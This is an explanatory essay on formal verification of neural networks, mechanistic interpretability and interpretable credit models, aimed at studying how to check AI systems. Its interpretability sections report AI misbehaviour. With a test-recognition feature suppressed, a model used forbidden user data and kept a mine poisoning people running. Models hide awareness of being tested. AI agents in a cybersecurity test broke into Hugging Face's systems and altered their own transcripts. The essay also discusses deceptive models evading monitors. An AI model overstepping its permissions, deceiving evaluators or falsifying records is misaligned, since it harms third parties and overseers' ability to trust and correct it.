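The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network takes the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults between the simulated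 cases.

Each network has 300 hidden units, while earlier verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-hard, as is finding the best decision tree. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, delays splitting units into their on and off cases for as long as it can. It gives every unit a provisional value, lets some of these values break the max(0, …) rule temporarily, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

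Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

It also found counterexamples. One network gave advice that disagreed with the lookup table, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The proof attempt had therefore revealed an unnecessary requirement in the specification.

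### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. The main track in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the queries, including these:

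| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
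| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu queries use the same ten properties as in 2017. Three tools settled all 186 queries, taking at most two minutes per query, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each VGG-16 query checks whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could change its label, and in some queries only one pixel may change. In the transformer queries every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range, and transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation, which are harder to bound. In both cases a proof covers only images very close to one photograph, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how the network will classify the next patient's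 scan. The controller certificates must hold for every state the controlled system can be in, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, though accuracy still falls as the guarantee gets stronger. One network that sorts small photographs into ten categories correctly classified 83.5% of the test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. When the guarantee had to cover changes of up to 8/255, the same kind of network correctly classified only 57.2% of the images, and the proofs covered 35.5%.

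The sentence filters show how far these methods are from verifying a language model. One filter is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. The verifier checks only the tiny network that classifies those numbers. The region it checks is a box that contains a sentence and many rewordings of it. A proof therefore covers rewordings nobody thought of only if the language model places them inside the box. A counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence.

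Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, although α,β-CROWN gave only one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than the winner, but Ladner and colleagues warn that these queries may not expose unsound tools, because their designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Rounding is another problem, because proofs often apply to a network that uses exact numbers, while computers round the numbers when they run it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a reviewer who relies on a "proved" result also has to trust the tool that produced it.

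These tools can probably handle the lender's small network. To prove that another late payment never lowers the estimated risk, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network, one of which receives one more late payment. Together the copies have 256 hidden units, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The competition also included similar requirements for networks used in databases. They were part of a group of 194 queries, all of which α,β-CROWN proved.

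### Models that are easier to check

A reviewer can check many properties of a small interpretable model without special software. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into one box per leaf and gives the same answer throughout each box. The reviewer can check that the tree never approves an applicant with four late payments by reading the leaves that such applicants can reach. Checking that another late payment never turns a refusal into an approval requires comparing pairs of leaves, and a nine-leaf tree has only 36 pairs.

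For an additive model without pair terms, simple bound propagation is exact because each feature appears in only one term. Suppose the highest points of the lender's four curves are 0.3, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.4. The largest possible log-odds of default are then

−2.2 + 0.3 + 1.1 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 1.2,

so the model never estimates a risk above 77%. If each curve has 30 steps, the reviewer looks at 120 heights instead of 810,000 combinations. Checking the effect of late payments means checking that one curve never falls. Pair terms make this harder, since the same feature then affects several terms, but the reviewer still has only a few surfaces to examine.

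The 300-tree ensemble's output is also constant within each box, but there are many more boxes. Its 2,100 tests can divide the space of four features into at most about 77 billion, which a computer could check one by one, though slowly. With 23 features, as in the FICO credit data, the same number of tests could produce about 10⁴⁵ boxes. Proving a property would then require bounds and splitting, as it does for a neural network.

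Interpretable models are easier to check, which is an argument for using them whether or not people understand them. This argument is not decisive, because a verifier can prove some of the same properties of a small neural network. Neither kind of proof shows that a model predicts well. Nobody can write a specification that identifies the borrowers who will default, so a lender still needs test data to measure accuracy.

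### Readable code with a proof attached

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than a credit model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specification. They expect these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. An AI would first learn a task with a neural network, and a second AI would study the network and rewrite what the network had learned as code. AI would then find a proof that the code meets its specification, and a simple program would check the proof before the hardware ran the code.

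Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the rewritten code need not perform worse, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning, and other programs can carry out a known algorithm just as efficiently. This assumes that what a network has learned can be written as code of manageable length, and there is little evidence that it can. Even in small models that OpenAI trained to have few connections, researchers could explain only parts of the computation.

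The argument for requiring proof is that if no proof exists that a computer has a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, because checking every possible state would amount to a proof. But the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

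### Proofs about effects on the world

An ACAS Xu proof covers the advice a network gives, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and how the advised aircraft responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The result could be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee of no harm.

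Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand the world model, though the AI system itself can stay opaque under this plan. They concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both interpretable and highly accurate. They would therefore require the system to be safe whatever people do within a stated range, without having to predict which action they will take. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops or steps into the road. If the range is too wide, however, the car may have to stay still to be provably safe.

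The most serious objection is that nobody can write the specification "does no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem themselves, with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about their life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would mean finding out what it believes, which is difficult for an opaque model. A simpler stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable system is optimizing to keep that number low.

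They reply that a specification can be narrower than "does no harm" and still be useful. For example, it could require that nobody can log into a computer without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. AI could also help to write harder specifications, for instance by finding cases on which two drafts disagree. This is a good answer for machines with a limited job, but general-purpose chatbots would still have no specification.

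Critics make a similar objection to the world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an online essay, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that software could not get accurate enough data about initial conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* puts the missing knowledge of microbiology at "like a thousand years of progress". In a discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter points out that a cautious world model does not solve the problem, because if it cannot tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw, it would have to forbid all code.

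Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula gives a strong guarantee over many steps only if the model is very accurate. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, the guaranteed probability after 1,000 steps is only 37%, compared with 99.9% for an error probability of one in a million.

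They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and writing down a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. A team that relies on tests also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, but may never say so.

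### Cheaper proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps in their plan were writing verified code and finding the proofs. People had built a verified operating system, but only with enormous effort. The best AI system they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library. They expected AI to improve quickly, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research results that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

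AI has also begun to build verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI program Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

A reviewer does not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. One checker that Tegmark and Omohundro describe is 300 lines of code. The effort needed to find proofs is therefore becoming a weaker objection to verification, at least for ordinary software. For a large neural network, a short proof of the desired property may not exist, and the property may be false. People also still have to decide whether the specification describes the right thing.

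## The case for looking inside a trained network

Nobody can write a specification for most of what a general-purpose chatbot does, so proofs are little help in deciding whether to release one. Rudin accepts that no interpretable model can yet replace such a chatbot. Some researchers conclude that developers should learn to work out what a large network computes, and do so before releasing it, since companies will keep building these networks anyway. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

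The best-known case for looking inside a trained network is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks that nobody can stop AI from advancing and that it is therefore important to understand the models before they become extremely powerful. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers in tests, so he compares questioning it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only when somebody tries them. If developers could see how the safeguards work inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

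Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for models that would reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought it was too early for laws to require these scans, but he wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

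### Reading one concept with a probe

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a small separate model that predicts from these numbers whether some concept is present. To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer might collect 1,000 requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the language model on them, and record the activations h at one layer. The developer then fits a logistic regression,

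probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the activations are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the weights are 1, 2 and −0.5, and b is −2. The sum is 1.4, which gives a probability of 80%. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still cheap enough to run on every request.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called probes a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. However, probes find only concepts that somebody thought to label. If most of the harmful requests in the training data happen to be commands, a probe can also learn to detect commands instead of harmful requests. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. For example, the activations of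 a network that scores loans might contain information about each borrower's sex that doesn't affect the score.

### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

To find concepts without labels, researchers first examined single units. In early image networks, some units had an obvious meaning. One responded to cars by detecting wheels below the body of a car. But Amodei and his colleagues found that most units in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

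Their explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units. Suppose a network has two units and three concepts, with these patterns:

- fraud = (1, 0)
- music = (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adding up the results and treating negative totals as zero. A text about fraud alone has activations (1, 0), which gives 1 for fraud and 0 for the other two concepts. A text about both fraud and music has activations (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. If each concept appears independently in one text in 100, two or more occur together in only about three texts in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third concept with only rare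 errors. But a person who looks only at the first unit will see it change in response to all three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

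‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features. Holding the columns of D to a fixed length prevents the network from reducing this penalty just by rescaling. Suppose one reconstruction uses two features with a total strength of 3 and has an error of 0.10, while another uses six features with a total strength of 5 and has an error of 0.02. If λ is 0.05, the first has the lower loss, at 0.25 against 0.27. If λ is 0.01, the second has the lower loss, at 0.07 against 0.13. The choice of λ therefore affects which features the method finds.

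People or another AI system then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% at most.

Researchers now disagree about how common superposition is. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined the units of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also argue that units are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They used single units to steer open models about as well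 as trained methods did. If they are right, reviewers may be able to skip the sparse autoencoder for some purposes, which would reduce the work these checks require.

### Changing a feature and tracing its effects

Researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing it and watching the output. They add a multiple of the feature's pattern d to the activations,

h′ = h + α × d,

and let the rest of the network run as usual. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

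An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one particular answer. Researchers first train a substitute for part of each layer that does roughly the same calculation using sparse features. They then run a prompt and hold fixed the model's choices about which earlier tokens to attend to, so that one feature's effect on another becomes a simple multiplication:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

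Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates Austin. In the graph, Austin's score of 6.0 might consist of 3.5 from Texas, 1.8 from "capital", 0.2 from other features and 0.5 from an error term (the numbers are invented). The error term covers whatever the substitute model failed to reproduce. Researchers drop the weakest connections to make the graph readable, then test it on the original model. If the graph is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento.

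### What Anthropic found before releasing its models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes an early attempt to use these methods in a pre-release assessment. Sonnet 4.5 often said it recognised that it was being tested, so Anthropic wanted to know whether that was the only reason it behaved well. The team looked for features that, over the course of training, had become more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One represented "fake or suspicious content".

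The team suppressed such features and reran its automated behavioural tests. In one test, the model had to train a content filter to more than 91.2% accuracy and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data out, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while writing that this broke the rules. In another test, the model managed a mine whose waste was poisoning people downstream. Normally it identified the situation as a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed it kept production going.

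Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests generally made it misbehave more often across the tests, though the trend was noisy. Even then, it misbehaved no more often than the earlier models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic therefore had evidence that the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable, but also that the model's improvement did not come entirely from recognising tests.

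The team sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 tempting prompts, to see how much the features mattered without any interference. Among the responses that did not mention a test, feature strength predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features probably influence behaviour, but they account for little of the variation between responses.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, calling it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The company concluded that developers need more realistic tests and should make audits of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations.

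For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic also used a method that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented the situation as a test without saying so.

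This tool is easier to use than a list of features, but its training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Later assessments looked for a wider range of concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, lists features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. The team used gradients to estimate which of these features affected the model's output.

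By November 2026, Anthropic was using an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of its behavioural tests. A second AI system scored the findings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's recognition of a test seemed to have affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post about the latest system card, reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

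cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Suppose the tests found misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, and all of it was in the 57% where recognition had no visible effect. The rate within that group would be about 1.8%. But the true rate in use could be higher or lower than that, because the situations that looked like tests may also have been the most tempting ones. Suppressing the relevant features and repeating the tests, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, would give a better estimate.

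These findings affected how far Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests, but they did not stop it from releasing Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5.2. The clearest recent change in its overall judgement came after incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than from these findings. Citing uncertainty after those incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk was still low for the next version.

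OpenAI has measured how well a monitor can detect problems by reading a model's written reasoning. This differs from using a probe or sparse autoencoder, which reads the model's activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Doubts among interpretability researchers

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This is not very surprising, because a probe is trained on the distinction the developer cares about, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations. The autoencoder may spread information about harm over many features or lose it in the reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that single units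 usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The result is a good reason to use probes for known dangers. It is weaker evidence for using them on unknown dangers, which have no labelled examples. In Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, features helped the team notice something it could then test by other means.

The main problem for a reviewer looking inside a network is the amount of material. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. They averaged the model's activations over a whole turn before applying the sparse autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary features were mostly about arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature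 concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the conversation 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, so a reviewer who used only the averages would lose detail.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) objects more generally to the usual argument for interpretability, that a deceptive model can fake its answers but would struggle to fake its internal processes. Nanda once accepted this argument but now calls it an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Sparse autoencoders have errors, concepts overlap, and nobody knows how to show that the tools haven't missed a deceptive process.

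One commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the last problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another replied that existing explanations cover at best 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. The suggestion also assumes that the part people understand is harmless, but many rules that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways.

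Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 40%. If their failures are independent, only 12% of deceptive models get past both, but if the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, it catches no additional ones. Even a 12% miss rate is far from high reliability, which Nanda tentatively takes to mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

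This is a convincing argument against relying on interpretability alone, but it does not show that the two kinds of check are equally weak. Another commenter pointed out that companies train their models heavily to sound friendly and honest, so a model's internal activity may be more informative than what it writes. This advantage would shrink if developers also trained models to make their activations look harmless.

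Both companies' teams have since narrowed their aims. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems. In December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed for a full understanding of how networks work, but over the previous year it had concentrated on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

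Lindsey's reasons for the change also make internal checks seem more necessary. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions, and investigators need to find out why.

Amodei's 2027 goal is to detect most model problems, so Anthropic could still meet it without fully understanding its models. But in late 2026 the goal looks far off. Anthropic's internal checks have found one important problem, that the models recognize tests without saying so, but incidents are still revealing others. It is also hard to tell when a developer has met the goal, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to compare with what the tools find.

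An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates why internal checks are needed and how little investigators can currently rely on them. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained altered passages. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any reading of the model's activations.

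Henry concludes that investigators need evidence that agents cannot edit so easily. That is reasonable, but the incident does not show that reading activations would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI said its ordinary monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier if it had been running.

### Are these explanations faithful?

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to most of these methods. A sparse autoencoder leaves some of the activations unexplained, an attribution graph describes a substitute for part of the network, and a written description of activations may be false. A reviewer who reads only the names of the features, like one who reads a saliency map, is relying on an explanation that may not match what the network computes.

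Interventions partly answer the objection because they test a claim on the model itself. When Anthropic suppressed a feature in Sonnet 4.5, the model began to use forbidden data, and that change in behaviour was real whether or not the feature had been labelled correctly. Anyone with access to the weights could repeat the experiment, just as a lender can check a counterfactual by running its model on an altered application.

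The explanation of the change can still be wrong. Pushing activations far from their usual values can put a network into a state that never occurs in use, so it may misbehave because the intervention has damaged it. Researchers can check for this by shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions. If the network misbehaves only when they suppress the feature in question, general damage is a less likely cause.

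The name may also be too narrow, because suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less wary of dubious requests as well as less likely to recognise a test. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to suppress the feature in situations that do not look like tests and see whether the model still behaves worse.

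This kind of experiment also does not show how often a feature matters in ordinary use. Suppressing the test-recognition features had a clear effect on Sonnet 4.5, but their natural strength hardly predicted its behaviour. Researchers can intervene only on features they have found, so a model can pass every such experiment and still have a fault that none of those features represents.

An internal check is more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for ruling faults out. If a company intends to release a chatbot anyway, confirming even a few faults is worth the effort. A bank that could use an accurate points score has much less reason to search a neural network for features, because its staff can read the score directly.

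## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A bank can rely on a points score only if it can build one that predicts well enough. If the bank would refuse more good borrowers or accept more bad ones with the best points score than with the 300-tree ensemble, choosing the readable model would leave the bank and its customers worse off. Rudin argues that on most noisy tabular problems, a readable model loses little or no accuracy. She and her colleagues support this with a mathematical argument about how many good models exist and with comparisons on real data.

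### Why many good models make a simple one likely

The argument concerns the Rashomon set, the models whose loss is within θ of the lowest. Semenova and colleagues consider a complex class with a simple class inside it. The complex class might contain every linear model of a borrower's features, and the simple class only those with a few whole-number weights. They prove that a large Rashomon set in the complex class contains many simple models, provided two conditions hold:

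- Every model in the set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ.
- The loss is smooth, so that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most K × δ, for some constant K.

The packing number of the Rashomon set is the largest number of balls of radius δ that fit inside it without overlapping. Each ball is centred on a good model, so by the first condition it also contains a simple one. Because the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

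Suppose that K is 1, the best complex model has a loss of 0.140 and θ is 0.010, so the set's limit is a loss of 0.150. If δ is 0.005, the simple model nearest to the best one has a loss of at most 0.145, so it belongs to the set. If δ is 0.030, its loss could be as high as 0.170, so it might not belong.

The result therefore depends heavily on the first condition. If a simple model lies very close to the best complex one, it will be nearly as accurate, however few other good models there are. A large Rashomon set matters more when simple models are thinly spread. Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. If only 0.1% are good, the number rises to 5,156. These numbers do not apply directly to real classes,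 because simple models such as points scores are not chosen by drawing linear models at random.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to check, and they suggest running several standard methods first. If methods that work in very different ways perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, the lowest training error fell and then levelled off while the share of good models in the class shrank, so past a certain point the extra complexity mostly added bad models.

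### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

The packing argument does not explain why Rashomon sets should be large for problems like loan default. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation in four steps.

First, noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of loans. If each mistake counts as 1, the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance events then reverse 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26% of loans and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

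Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to performance on new cases. For a Rashomon set of M models, the 2023 paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − ε, no model's true error exceeds its training error by more than

(2/3n) × log(M/ε) + √( (2σ²/n) × log(M/ε) ),

where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the models. (This version of the set contains the models whose true error is close to the lowest.) With 2,000 loans, 1,000 models and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.3 percentage points when σ² is 0.09 and 4.7 points when it is 0.19.

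In the third step, the analyst sees this gap in the validation data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. The researchers simulated this step on four real data sets by adding noise to the outcomes and choosing tree depth by validation score. The chosen trees became shallower as the researchers added more noise.

Finally, a larger share of the models in a simpler class are nearly as good as the best one. The researchers observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. Once good models make up a large share of the class, the packing argument suggests that an even simpler class may contain some of them.

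This argument convincingly explains why more complex models are often little more accurate on small, noisy data sets, but it is weaker for large ones. With 200,000 loans instead of 2,000, the limit in the second step falls from 4.7 points to 0.4, so the analyst has much less reason to simplify.

"Simpler" also has a broad meaning in this argument. For example, training a neural network with a stronger penalty on its weights can stop it from fitting noise. This makes the network mathematically simpler, but a loan officer still cannot read it.

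### Where the argument breaks down

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. In her 2025 essay on Breiman, she contrasts them with computer vision, where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She groups language with vision and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both.

If a complicated function determines every label exactly, few models may be nearly as accurate as the best one, and those few may all be complicated. Rudin and colleagues use this to explain why simplifying an existing opaque model usually reduces accuracy, even when training a simple model on real outcomes does not. The lender's ensemble gives each applicant one definite risk, so a faithful imitation has to reproduce all the variation in its predictions, including what came from fitting noise. A points score trained on actual loans does not have to.

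Whether a simple model can compete depends on how much data there is and how complicated the underlying pattern is, as well as on noise. Images of handwritten digits have little noise, yet almost any method classifies them well because the digits look so different from one another. The next word in a text is often uncertain, since many words could follow "she ordered a", but large language models still predict it better than small ones. They learn from so much text that the noise does little to limit how much complexity they can use.

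The condition that every good model has a simple one nearby can also fail. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable, partly because a single, deeper tree can reproduce any boosted ensemble exactly. But that tree may have too many leaves to read. Semenova and colleagues cite a mathematical result about functions that divide the inputs into N boxes and give a constant answer in each. The bound on their error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many boxes with four features and about 8.4 million times as many with 23. Real trees often do much better because only a few features matter, but nobody can assume this in advance.

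*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse where interactions among many features dominate, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. In an extreme case, borrowers default exactly when an odd number of three independent conditions hold, each with a 50% probability. Knowing whether any one or two of the conditions hold leaves the risk of default at 50%, so an additive model can do no better than guessing, even with terms for every pair. A tree with eight leaves predicts every case correctly. With the same rule and ten conditions, the tree would need 1,024 leaves, and neither kind of model would be both readable and accurate.

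Even if a good simple model exists, an algorithm may not find it in the time available, or people may not be able to read it. Any function that gives risks between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a function with only ten values. But the group of applicants who receive each value can have any shape, so even a function with ten values may be impossible to describe on paper.

### Credit data from FICO

In 2018 FICO, Google and several universities ran a competition to explain opaque models that predicted loan default. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no interpretable model would be accurate on these data, which describe applicants' credit histories with 23 features. Roughly half the applicants defaulted, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model and tested each on ten different portions of the data. The table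 gives the averages and the spread across those portions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |

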